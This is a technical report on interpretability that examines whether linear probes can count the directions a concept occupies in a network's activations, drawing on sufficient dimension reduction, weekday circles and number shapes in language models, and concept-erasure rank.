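# Can Linear Probes Measure How Many Directions a Concept Occupies?

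## Linear probes and the question of how many directions

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether it can predict some property of the input from them. The property, or concept, may be the part of speech of a word, the truth of a statement or the speed of a ball in a video. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in earlier language systems. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the same idea for image networks. They compared their probes to thermometers because a probe has its own parameters but doesn't change the network it measures. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes'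 error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the last block.

From a result like this, a researcher can tell whether a concept is readable at some layer, and how well. More recently, researchers have also tried to use probes to measure how many directions the concept takes up inside the network. Understanding what that could mean requires some geometry.

### Representations, directions and projection

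At a given layer, a network produces a list of d numbers for each input. This list, written X, is the input's representation, a point in d-dimensional space. Real layers often have 768 or 1,024 dimensions, but two are enough to draw a picture.

Suppose an input is represented by the point (3, 1) in a plane. A direction is an arrow of length one in this plane, such as u = (0.6, 0.8). To project the point onto u, we multiply the matching coordinates and add the results, which gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. This is how far the point lies along u. To remove the direction, we subtract 2.6 times u, or (1.56, 2.08), from the point. This leaves (1.44, −1.08), whose projection onto u is zero. Doing this to every input collapses the plane onto the line at right angles to u. A linear method can then recover where the inputs lay along u only if their position on the remaining line is correlated with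 it.

A set of independent directions spans a subspace with as many dimensions as there are directions, up to the full d. One direction spans a line, and two span a plane. The number of directions a concept occupies is therefore the dimension of its subspace, assuming it has one. That assumption comes from the linear representation hypothesis, which *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) summarises as the proposal that networks encode high-level concepts as linear directions in activation space.

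### Fitting a probe

Write $x_i$ for the representation of input i as a row of d numbers, $y_i$ for its label, w for a column of d coefficients and b for a constant. When the label is a quantity such as speed, the usual probe is a least-squares regression, which picks the w and b with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \sum_i (x_i w + b - y_i)^2$$

When the label is yes or no (1 or 0), the usual choice is logistic regression. It turns the same weighted sum into a probability $p_i$ and penalises confident mistakes heavily:

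$$\min_{w,b}\ -\sum_i \big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x_i w+b)}}$$

Both problems are convex, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio used the multiclass version, which has one column of coefficients per class.

The direction associated with a linear probe comes from its fitted w. In a yes-or-no probe, the points with $x w + b = 0$ form a flat boundary between the two classes, and w is perpendicular to it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) divides w by its length and uses the result as the concept direction. The mean-difference direction takes less computation because it needs no fitting. It is the vector from the average representation of one class to the average representation of the other. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) scores a new input by its projection onto such a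 vector and treats a larger projection as more of the concept.

A small neural network would often score higher than a linear probe. *What, Where, and How* (2026) gives the standard reason for using a linear probe anyway, which is that it tests how readily a property can be read out, without adding capacity of its own. A more flexible probe might compute the property from other information, and its score would then partly reflect that computation.

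Most researchers add a ridge penalty, λ times the squared length of w, to the quantity that the fit minimises, which discourages large coefficients. *Linear Models*, a guide in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, notes that a larger penalty shrinks the coefficients more and makes them more robust to collinearity, that is, to coordinates that nearly duplicate one another. In an extreme case, both coordinates hold the same number s, which is also the label. The coefficients (1, 0), (0, 1) and (5, −4) all predict s perfectly, though they point in very different directions. Their squared lengths are 1, 1 and 41. A very small ridge penalty gives a solution close to (0.5, 0.5), whose squared length is 0.5. The penalty determines this direction, since the others fit the data equally well.

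### Scoring a probe

Researchers score a probe on inputs held out from training. By default, scikit-learn reports accuracy (the share of correct predictions) for classifiers and R squared for regressions. Accuracy needs a baseline because, if nine inputs in ten lack the concept, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen input with the concept higher than a randomly chosen input without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. In *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) report an AUROC of 0.885 for a probe on V-JEPA 2, a video network, that predicts whether a hand in an image is touching an object.

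R squared compares the probe's squared error with that of someone who always guesses the average label:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

R squared is 1 when the predictions $\hat y_i$ are perfect and 0 when they all equal the average $\bar y$. It has no lower bound. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) trained probes on scenes in one drawing style and tested them on another, and R squared fell as low as −58.8. The scale of the representation had shifted between the styles, but the probes' predictions for a trained network still correlated with the true positions, at 0.65 on average.

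The choice of penalty can also change the score. Kutluozen and colleagues read object positions from an untrained image network with random weights. The average R squared was 0.33 with a fixed ridge penalty and 0.66 when they chose the penalty by cross-validation. The fixed penalty had affected the random features more because they vary less. So even a measure of how well a concept can be read depends on how the probe is fitted.

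### Covariance and changes of coordinates

The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means: positive if they rise together, zero if there is no linear relation. Cov(X) is the d-by-d table of covariances between all pairs of coordinates, and Cov(X, Y) is the list of covariances between each coordinate and the label. Least squares combines the two. When Cov(X) has an inverse, the solution without a penalty is

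$$w = \mathrm{Cov}(X)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

A linear probe can give weight to a coordinate that carries no information about the label on its own. Suppose S and N are independent hidden quantities, each with variance 1, the label is S, and the network's two coordinates are S + N and N. The second coordinate has zero covariance with the label, but the formula gives w = (1, −1) because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels N and leaves exactly S.

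The same example illustrates an invertible reparameterisation, a change of coordinates from X to XA where the matrix A has an inverse. Starting from the coordinates (S, N), the matrix A with rows (1, 0) and (1, 1) produces (S + N, N). Nothing is lost, since multiplying by the inverse brings the old coordinates back. Every probe survives too, as Jin and colleagues note with a one-line identity:

$$(XA)(A^{-1}w) = Xw$$

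When X is transformed to XA, the probe w becomes A⁻¹w and makes the same prediction for every input. For example, with S = 3 and N = 1, the point (3, 1) becomes (4, 1) and the probe (1, 0) becomes (1, −1). The output is 3 in both cases.

A change of coordinates can alter lengths and angles. The probe (1, 0) has length 1 and lies along an axis, while its counterpart (1, −1) has length 1.41 and lies at 45 degrees to both axes. The two probes make the same predictions, each in its own coordinates. But the change does affect a ridge penalty, which depends on the probe's length, and the removal of a direction, which uses orthogonal projection. Both depend on a metric, the rule that defines lengths and right angles in the space. Jin and colleagues therefore argue that a quantity presented as intrinsic must either stay the same after such a change of coordinates or come with a statement of which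 geometry it assumes. This seems a fair requirement for a count of directions.

### Why researchers want a count

The number of directions matters partly for practical reasons. Researchers steer a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its representations, and erase a concept by removing one or more directions. Both are simplest when a single vector is enough, as it sometimes is. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, cite earlier work that controlled refusal, a language model's habit of declining harmful requests, through one direction or a few. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) studies over-refusal, where models refuse harmless requests, and counts the principal components (the directions of greatest variance, in order) needed to cover 80% of the variance in the activations. Over-refusal needed substantially more than the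 refusal of harmful requests, which suggests, according to the paper, that removing only a few directions may target the wrong ones. I would treat this as a warning more than a measurement, because harmless requests also differ in topic and wording, which adds to the variance.

Research on truth shows how a probe can fail when the number of directions is miscounted. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) recounts, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler found that probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that truth in language models occupies a plane, with a separate direction for whether the statement is negated. A lie detector built on one direction could therefore score very well in tests that contain no negated statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared directions for "is true" and "is false" across 16 language models and found that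 they are not exact opposites, which they would be if truth lay on a single axis. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from directions that work across many domains to directions that work in only one, and the narrow ones steered the models more effectively.

The other motive is theoretical. A small count suggests that the network keeps a concept as a compact variable that other computations can look up, while a large count suggests that the concept is spread over many features, with no single place to read or change it. Joseph and colleagues applied this reasoning to video networks. If such a network worked like a physics engine, the software that computes motion in a video game, the heading of a moving ball should fit into a low-dimensional subspace. They counted tens of directions for the heading and used this as part of their case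 against the physics-engine view. Such an argument works only if the count is a property of the representation.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A high score shows that a linear readout of the concept exists, but not that the network learned to provide one. In Alain and Bengio's small digit classifier, random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. Belinkov describes a control by Hewitt and Liang for a related problem. They give the probe randomised labels, which it can only memorise, and subtract its score on these from its score on the real ones. Linear probes tend to do well on this test, which suggests that they aren't just memorising but leaves open whether the network uses what they find. Belinkov calls this a main limitation of the method, and it is why researchers turn to interventions.

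A linear probe's accuracy also doesn't show how much of the representation a concept fills. Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation with two hidden numbers. They trained a network to report those numbers, with a penalty on large weights, and compared it with an untrained network of the same shape. At a width of 1,024, linear probes recovered both numbers almost perfectly from either network. Yet two principal components carried 99.57% of the variance in the trained network, while the top two carried about 25% in the untrained one, with the rest trailing off over hundreds more.

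The probe's own output doesn't show how many directions a concept occupies, either, because a two-class logistic probe reduces its inputs to one number, $xw$. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compares the projection onto a mean-difference direction with a logistic probe on all 1,024 coordinates, and proposes that if they score alike, a single direction describes the separation well. But the probe also uses only one direction, so this compares one direction with another. To look for more directions, researchers usually remove the one the probe found, fit a new probe to what remains and repeat.

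So what more does one need, beyond a successful probe, before one may say how many directions a concept occupies? At the least, a decision about what to count. Five different quantities can pass for the answer, and nothing guarantees that they agree. (The rank of an edit, in this list, is the number of independent directions that it alters.)

- The generating dimension is the number of latent variables that the rule producing the label uses.
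- The sufficient linear dimension is the smallest number of linear projections of X after which the rest of X adds nothing about the label Y.
- The guarding rank is the smallest rank of a linear edit that hides the concept from a stated class of probes.
- The iterative erasure count is the number of times a researcher can fit a probe and remove its direction before a stated stopping rule ends the procedure.
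- The used dimension is the fewest directions through which an intervention changes the model's behaviour as a change in the concept would.

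## Generating dimension and sufficient linear dimension

Generating dimension and sufficient linear dimension are both properties of a population, meaning the full joint distribution of inputs, representations and labels. They don't depend on how many inputs a researcher has collected, which probe she fits or when she stops, so Jin and colleagues distinguish them from the numbers a procedure returns.

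The generating dimension counts the latent variables that determine the label, where latent variables are the quantities used to generate the input. For example, a simulator that renders a video of a ball first samples a speed, a heading and a starting position. If the label is "faster than two metres per second", it depends only on the speed, so the generating dimension is 1. This count does not depend on the representation X, so it is the same for every network and every layer.

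The sufficient linear dimension does involve X. It is the smallest r for which some d-by-r matrix B satisfies

$$Y \perp X \mid XB$$

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given". Each column of B is a direction, so XB is a list of r projections. The condition holds when knowing these r numbers lets you predict Y as well as knowing all d coordinates. The identity matrix always satisfies it, so r is never more than d, and r is 0 only when X carries no information about Y.

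"Linear" refers only to the projections. The best prediction of Y can be any function of the r numbers they produce, including a nonlinear one. A concept can therefore have a small sufficient dimension even when a linear probe for it scores at chance.

### The central subspace

Statisticians worked on this question long before anyone probed a neural network. In 1922 R. A. Fisher called a summary of data sufficient when it contains all the relevant information about an unknown parameter. Cook (2007), in *Fisher Lecture*, applies the idea to regression, where the aim is to replace many predictors with a few combinations of them without losing information about the response. In probing, the coordinates of X are the predictors and the label is the response. *Sufficient Dimension Reduction for High-Dimensional Regression and Low-Dimensional Embedding* (2021), a tutorial, credits Li with the "effective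 dimension reduction space" in 1991 and Cook with the central subspace a few years later.

A subspace is a dimension reduction subspace if a matrix B whose columns form a basis for it satisfies the condition above. There are always many such subspaces because adding a superfluous direction to one gives another, as *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* (2009) points out. The central subspace is the intersection of all dimension reduction subspaces, provided that this intersection is itself one.

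The central subspace does not always exist. Suppose X is a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the label is cos²θ. The first coordinate alone determines the label, and so does the second, since cos²θ = 1 − sin²θ. Each axis is therefore a dimension reduction subspace, but the two axes meet only at the origin, which contains no information about the label, so there is no central subspace. The smallest r is still 1. *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) notes more generally that a dimension reduction subspace exists even when the central subspace does not, so a smallest r exists too.

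According to *Test function* (2011), the central subspace exists exactly when there is only one sufficient subspace of the smallest dimension. This holds if the points fill a convex region, one without holes or dents. Points on a perfect circle don't fill such a region, but they do once noise scatters them over the whole plane. So for a concept on a circle, the number of directions can be definite even when more than one set of directions would do.

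### Why a change of coordinates leaves the number alone

The sufficient linear dimension meets the requirement that Jin and colleagues set for an intrinsic quantity. Let Z = XA, where A has an inverse. Knowing Z is then the same as knowing X, and $Z(A^{-1}B) = XB$, so

$$Y \perp X \mid XB \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad Y \perp Z \mid Z(A^{-1}B)$$

The matrix $A^{-1}B$ has r columns, like B, so Z needs no more directions than X. Since X = ZA⁻¹, the same argument with X and Z swapped shows that X needs no more directions than Z.

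The directions themselves do change, as the probe for S did in the earlier example with coordinates (S + N, N). Jin and colleagues use this to build test cases. They take d independent normal variables, label each input by the sign of one of them, and mix all of them with an arbitrary invertible matrix A. Every observed coordinate may then correlate with the label, yet the sufficient dimension is 1 for every A.

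The statistical literature contains versions of the same result for the central mean subspace, a close relative that covers only the average of Y given X, not its whole distribution. *Determining the dimension of iterative Hessian transformation* takes the result from Cook and Li (2002), and *A Theory of Feature Learning in Kernel Models* (2023) includes it as a lemma. The two subspaces coincide for a yes-or-no label, because the average of a label coded 0 or 1 is the probability of "yes", which determines the whole distribution. They can differ when Y is a quantity. For example, if Y is S₁ plus noise whose spread depends on S₂, the average of Y depends only on S₁, but its full distribution also depends on S₂.

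The proof covers only linear changes of coordinates. A network's layers apply nonlinear functions, so a concept's sufficient dimension may rise or fall from one layer to the next even if no information is lost.

### Small cases where the numbers differ

In the cases below, S₁ and S₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and θ is equally likely to be any angle.

| Label | Coordinates of X | Generating dimension | Sufficient linear dimension |
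|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of S₁ + S₂ | S₁, S₂ | 2 | 1 |
| Angle θ | sin θ, cos θ | 1 | 2 |
| Sign of S₁ × S₂ | S₁, S₂ | 2 | 2 |

A label defined as the sign of S₁ + S₂ depends on two latent variables, but one direction is enough to determine it. The projection onto (1, 1) gives the sum, and the sign of the sum is the label, so knowing S₁ and S₂ separately adds no further information about the label.

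The angle is the opposite case. Any single projection of the point (sin θ, cos θ) equals cos(θ − φ) for some fixed φ, and one projection is never enough to recover θ because a cosine takes nearly every value twice in each turn. If the projection onto the cosine axis is 0.5, for example, θ may be 60 or 300 degrees, and only the sine distinguishes them. A network that stored θ itself as a coordinate would have a sufficient dimension of 1, though the information would be the same. The sufficient dimension also depends on the label. If the label is only whether θ lies between 0 and 180 degrees, the sine is enough.

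The product of S₁ and S₂ is positive when they have the same sign, so the label is positive in two opposite quadrants of the plane and negative in the other two. The two directions together determine the label, but one direction cannot. Fixing the projection onto one direction confines the point to a straight line, and any line that misses the origin passes through both positive and negative quadrants. A linear probe finds neither direction, because both classes have their mean at the origin by symmetry. The mean-difference direction is therefore the zero vector, and a least-squares probe finds no linear relation with the label.

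Finding a B that works proves only that r is large enough. To show that fewer directions fail, Jin and colleagues give an argument for a label that consists of r independent normal quantities, S = (S₁, …, S_r), mixed linearly with noise in X. Suppose someone keeps m projections and calls them Z. The remaining uncertainty about S is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(S \mid Z) = I_r - \mathrm{Cov}(S,Z)\,\mathrm{Var}(Z)^{+}\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z,S)$$

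where I_r is the identity matrix and the plus sign marks a generalised inverse, which exists even when an ordinary inverse doesn't. The subtracted matrix has rank at most m. Since X determines S exactly in their construction, a sufficient Z must bring the uncertainty down to zero, and subtracting a matrix of rank m from I_r can do that only if m is at least r.

### Generating dimension depends on the description

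The generating dimension of 2 in the first row of the table depends on the choice of latent variables, unlike the 1 next to it. The variables U = (S₁ + S₂)/√2 and V = (S₁ − S₂)/√2 are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and they produce exactly the same inputs and labels. But in terms of U and V, the label is the sign of U, so its generating dimension is 1. No observation of the inputs, the labels or the network could show that S₁ and S₂, rather than U and V, are the real latent variables.

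If nonlinear redescriptions are also allowed, any single-valued label has generating dimension 1, because the label itself can be treated as a latent variable. A weekday could be one variable with seven values, seven yes-or-no variables, or a position on a circle. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the generating dimension as relative to an assumed model of the data. They also cite Locatello and colleagues on the wider problem that nobody can recover the factors behind a dataset from the data without further assumptions.

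The generating dimension is still useful when a researcher wrote the generator herself, as with a simulated ball, because it is the number of her variables that the label uses. It doesn't predict how many directions a network will need, since the table has some cases where it is too high and others where it is too low.

### Three thermometers

A room has a temperature S, measured from its usual level, with variance 1. Three thermometers hang in it, and thermometer i reads

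$$X_i = S + \text{noise}_i$$

The noises are independent and normal, with variances 1, 2 and 4. The representation is the list of three readings, and the label is S.

Every coordinate predicts the label. Used alone, the thermometers reach an R squared of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20. These add up to 1.03, more than a perfect score, which is already a sign that the readings share their information. The formula for the probability density of the readings at a given temperature s makes this exact. It is the exponential of

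$$-\frac{(x_1-s)^2}{2}-\frac{(x_2-s)^2}{4}-\frac{(x_3-s)^2}{8}$$

plus a constant. After one expands the squares, some terms contain only the readings and some contain only s. The one term that contains both is s times

$$T = x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{4}x_3$$

The readings can therefore affect the estimate of s only through T. For example, readings of (1, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0) both give T = 2, so the best estimate of the temperature is 0.73 for both, with a remaining variance of 0.36. One direction is sufficient, and its weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 are the inverses of the noise variances.

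Cook proves the general version. If the average of X moves with the label inside a subspace Γ, and the noise around that average is normal with the same covariance Δ for every label, then Γ weighted by the inverse of Δ is sufficient. This holds for any distribution of the label. *Principal Fitted Components for Dimension Reduction in Regression* adds that any other sufficient reduction determines this one, so it contains nothing unnecessary.

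The weighted average reaches an R squared of 0.64. A plain average of the three readings reaches only 0.56, because it gives the worst thermometer as much weight as the best. The first principal component reaches 0.43, which is lower than the best thermometer alone. It gives the most weight to the reading that varies most, which comes from the worst thermometer. If the three noise variances were equal, the first principal component, the plain average and the sufficient direction would all be the same.

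The differences X₁ − X₂ and X₂ − X₃ contain no S, and their noise is uncorrelated with the noise in T. The coordinates (T, X₁ − X₂, X₂ − X₃) are an invertible reparameterisation of the three readings. All three original readings predict the temperature, but in the new coordinates only T does. Counting predictive coordinates would therefore give three for the original readings and one for the new coordinates, although the sufficient dimension is 1 in both cases.

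Redundant readings do not increase the sufficient linear dimension. A hundred more thermometers of this kind would improve the estimate but still leave one sufficient direction. Repeated erasure, however, gives a dimension greater than one for these same readings.

In one of Cook's examples from real data, four shell measurements of horse mussels (the logarithms of height, length, mass and width) predict muscle mass, and his comparison of models found no need for more than one combination of them. In another, the predictors of protein content in ground wheat are reflectances at six wavelengths. Every pair of them has a correlation between 0.92 and 0.9991, but Cook found that one combination was not enough and two were, because the small differences between the wavelengths carried information about protein that their common level did not. So correlation among the coordinates doesn't establish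 whether the sufficient dimension is 1 or larger.

The definition is also very strict. Suppose that the third thermometer becomes slightly noisier as the room warms. Its squared reading then carries a little information about S beyond what T contains, and the sufficient dimension rises from 1 to 2, however slight the effect. R squared would hardly change. Real representations surely contain many such small effects, so the exact sufficient dimension of a concept in a layer of 4,096 coordinates may be very large and of little interest. In practice, researchers want the number of directions needed to hold nearly all the information, so they must state a tolerance.

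### Circles in language models

Real language models have features like the angle in the table. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that language models represent in more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary, and grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions. In GPT-2, three of the groups represented the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B.

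The paper defines irreducible features to distinguish such cases from pairs of separate one-dimensional concepts. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two statistically independent parts, such as latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, such as dog breeds with one direction each. A circle cannot be split in either way. Real data meet these conditions only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups by degree of irreducibility. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

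The researchers then tested whether models use the circles to compute. On sums such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29, though Llama got 143 of 144 on the months. A linear probe with two outputs, the sine and cosine of the day's position in the week, located the circle within the five leading principal components. The researchers moved the representation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire layer with that of a prompt about the other day, so two directions were nearly enough for this task.

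A continuous angle needs both directions, but a week has only seven values. Projecting seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 onto a suitable line puts them at seven different positions, about −0.97, −0.78, −0.43, 0, 0.43, 0.78 and 0.97. Without noise, this one projection would identify the day, and the sufficient dimension would be 1. However, the smallest gap between two days shrinks from 0.87 in the plane to 0.19 on the line, so whether the second direction matters depends on how widely the representations of each day scatter.

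In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) measured this scatter in Llama 3.1 8B, using nearly 33,000 excerpts of web text that end in a weekday. A representation typically lay 0.65 of the circle's radius from its day's centre. Most of that distance came from the preceding text, which shifted all seven days alike. After the researchers subtracted this shift, 0.23 remained. If the remaining scatter is the same in every direction, it is about 0.16 along any one line. That is nearly as large as the smallest gap of 0.19, so one projection would often confuse two days that are well separated in the plane. If the scatter is also normally distributed and the same for every day, Cook's result applies and the sufficient dimension within the plane is exactly 2.

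The shift resembles the N in S + N. If other coordinates of the layer contain the same shift, a probe can use them to cancel it, and the best two directions for the weekday then lie partly outside the plane in which the circle appears.

Gupta and colleagues also questioned whether the circle is a continuous scale. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Tuesday" moves the representation towards Monday and "very late" moves it towards Wednesday, as if position on the circle also encoded the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation with clock time lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. Moving the representation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than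 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance along the clock-time direction outside the plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. When a prompt left it unclear which of two days was meant, the representation moved towards the centre of the circle instead of along the arc between them.

At least for weekdays, then, seven separate clusters in a plane seem a better description than a continuous circle. The count is still two, because the clusters need two directions just as the circle did. Weekday and time of day are both parts of "when", but the model represents them in almost perpendicular directions, so the count is specific to a particular label.

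Numbers have turned out to occupy more than a plane. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three language models and compared candidate shapes for each quantity in the calculation, such as an operand or a carried digit. A torus or a ribbon, their term for a helix whose radius changes with the value, won all 338 comparisons that had a clear winner. A ribbon is a curve, so one variable specifies a point on it, but it can bend through five dimensions. When there is noise around the curve, each of these dimensions can help identify the value. A concept with generating dimension 1 can therefore have a sufficient linear dimension of 5, or more if its curve bends through more dimensions.

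Kumar and colleagues' probes returned even larger subspaces, with a median of nine dimensions. Changing only the dimensions that the shape occupied, five at most, kept about 61% of the effect on the model's output. Many of the shapes also seem to belong to some other quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 comes from 3 × 7 = 21, so a model that represents 21 has already represented the 1. When the researchers removed such related quantities and fitted the shapes again, the evidence for the shape grew in 19% of cases. They took this as a sign that the concept had a shape of its own, and classed the other 81% as inherited. Their results depend on which related quantities they listed beforehand, and the test's design almost guarantees that a digit that follows entirely from another quantity will be classed as inherited. Even so, a dimension measured for one digit may be the dimension of the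 product it came from.

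## Limits set by the label: what one probe reads and what must be removed

However many dimensions a concept fills in a representation, the label limits how many of them a single linear probe can use. A probe that chooses among K classes computes one score per class,

$$f_j(x) = x w_j + b_j, \qquad j = 1, \dots, K$$

and predicts the class with the highest score. Which score is highest depends only on the differences between scores, and every difference is a combination of the K − 1 vectors w₁ − w_K, …, w_{K−1} − w_K. The probe therefore uses at most K − 1 directions.

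Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, state this as a proposition. Let Π be the orthogonal projection onto the subspace that those K − 1 vectors span. Then for any two classes j and k,

$$f_j(x\Pi) - f_k(x\Pi) = f_j(x) - f_k(x)$$

because the part of x outside the subspace is perpendicular to every difference of weight vectors. The probe predicts the same class for xΠ as for x. For example, suppose three classes have the weight vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with no constants. The inputs (5, 1, 0) and (7, 3, 2) differ by 2 in every coordinate, so the score differences are the same for both. The probe cannot register movement along (1, 1, 1), and only two directions are left for it to use.

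Hoang and colleagues trained such probes on 21 language models. In one task, the answer was hidden in a list of 35 key-value pairs, and the probe predicted which of 11 positions held it. At the best layer, probe accuracy was 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and 70.7% for Mamba 2.8B, which processes text through a running state instead of attention. Both probes read at most ten directions. In a second task, with seven possible positions, the limit was six. These models have at least 1,024 coordinates per layer, so the low limit comes entirely from the number of classes. The limit applies to each fitted probe separately, and probes from other layers or random seeds may use different directions.

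A regression has no common shift to subtract, so a probe with m outputs reads up to m directions. For weekdays, a probe with seven classes reads up to six directions, Engels and colleagues' probe with sine and cosine outputs reads two, and a probe for "weekend or not" reads one. All three could run on the same layer of the same model.

For a yes-or-no concept, K − 1 is 1, so a linear probe reads one direction, or none if its coefficients are all zero, whatever the representation is like.

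### Can a one-dimensional match rule out several directions?

This ceiling undermines the comparison in *Beyond Fixed Directions* between a mean-difference projection and a full probe. The comparison used 400 prompts for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Half were mathematics problems, which call for reasoning, and half were trivia questions, which call for factual recall. At its best layer, the projection onto the mean-difference direction classified 99.75% of held-out prompts correctly, with an AUROC of 1.0000. A probe on all 1,024 coordinates and the projection onto that probe's weight vector both matched these figures.

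The paper argues that a full probe on 1,024 coordinates can use any combination of them, so it would beat any single projection if the network spread the distinction over several weakly correlated directions, such as prompt length, topic and format. The full probe only matched a single projection, which the paper takes as evidence against an encoding in several directions. It limits this claim to classification on these 400 prompts.

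The argument is partly right, in that the mean-difference direction can do worse than the best linear direction. In the three-thermometer example, the direction of covariance with the temperature is the plain average of the readings, which did worse than the best weighting. A match therefore shows that the mean-difference direction lost little or nothing compared with the fitted one.

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of length, topic and format, so it is itself a single projection and cannot beat every single projection, however the network encodes the distinction. Projecting onto the probe's own weight vector w has to give the same AUROC as the probe, because dividing w by its norm and dropping the constant b leaves the order of the inputs unchanged.

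Suppose reasoning prompts also varied more than factual ones along five further directions. A classifier that can square its inputs would benefit from this difference in spread. Neither the mean-difference projection nor the full linear probe would use this difference, and the two would still match each other even though the sufficient dimension would be 6.

Perfect scores further weaken the comparison, because many directions can reach them. Near layer 15, the mean-difference and probe directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 (1 would mean the same direction), yet both separated the prompts almost perfectly. A classifier using only weighted word counts reached 96% accuracy, so the two groups also differ in vocabulary. A real test for further directions would compare one projection with a classifier that combines two or more nonlinearly, because the single projection could score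 lower.

### How many directions an edit must remove

One can also ask how many directions an edit must remove before probes fail. Researchers developed this approach for practical reasons, such as keeping a classifier from using gender. *Null It Out* (2020) calls a label guarded with respect to a class of classifiers if none of them can predict it more accurately than always guessing its most common value. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) replaces accuracy with the amount of information about the label that a family of predictors can extract, and requires this amount to fall below a small threshold. This report uses the criterion from *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023), which requires that no linear predictor do better than the best constant prediction on any loss that is convex in the prediction, such as squared error or logistic loss.

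A linear edit replaces X with XT, where T is a d-by-d matrix. It subtracts x(I − T) from each input x, so its rank is the rank of I − T. The guarding rank is the smallest rank of a linear edit that hides the label. Jin and colleagues require a stated loss and baseline for it, as well as a stated class of predictors.

The cross-covariance rank is the rank of the table

$$\Sigma = \mathrm{Cov}(X, \varphi(Y))$$

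where φ(Y) is a stated numerical encoding of the label. The table has one row per coordinate and one column per number in the encoding. For K classes the usual encoding is one-hot, which means K numbers, of which the input's own class gets 1 and the others 0. Column j then equals P(Y = j) times the difference between the mean of class j and the overall mean. The columns add up to zero, so the rank is at most K − 1. For a yes-or-no label it is 1 if the two class means differ and 0 if they coincide. For weekdays it is 2 if the seven means lie exactly in a plane, and up to 6 if they deviate from it.

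For categorical labels, these two ranks are equal when the predictors are linear and the losses are convex. The proof starts from Belrose and colleagues' theorem that a representation gives linear predictors no information about the label if and only if all classes have the same mean.

Assume that they do, and call the common mean μ. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality makes the average loss over a class at least as large as the loss at the average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction over a class is its prediction at the class mean, which is μW + b for every class. So

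$$\mathbb{E}\,L(XW+b,\,Y) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\,L(\mu W+b,\,Y)$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a constant prediction, so no linear predictor can beat the best constant.

Now assume that the means differ. Take a yes-or-no label with the logistic loss, and start from the best constant prediction, p = P(Y = 1), with all coefficients at zero. The slope of the expected loss with respect to w is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-Y)X] = -\mathrm{Cov}(X,Y)$$

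This is not zero, so a small step of w along Cov(X, Y) lowers the loss, and a linear predictor beats the best constant. With K classes, the same calculation gives one column of Σ for each class.

To get from means to ranks, apply an edit T. The covariance of the edited representation with the label is TᵀΣ, so T hides the label exactly when TᵀΣ = 0. This is the same as

$$(I-T)^\top \Sigma = \Sigma$$

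The rank of a product never exceeds the rank of either factor, so the rank of I − T must be at least the rank of Σ. Projecting the representation orthogonally off the column space of Σ reaches this bound, because I − T is then the projection onto that space. Adding a constant to the edit does not change any covariance, so affine edits need the same minimum rank.

One direction is therefore always enough for a yes-or-no label, whether there are two coordinates or 4,096. The guarding rank meets Jin and colleagues' criterion for intrinsic quantities, because a change of coordinates turns Σ into AᵀΣ, which has the same rank. But we learn almost nothing about the network from it, because it is 1 whether the network keeps the concept in one coordinate or spreads it over a thousand, as long as the class means differ. With more classes, the guarding rank is more informative because it can be lower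 than K − 1.

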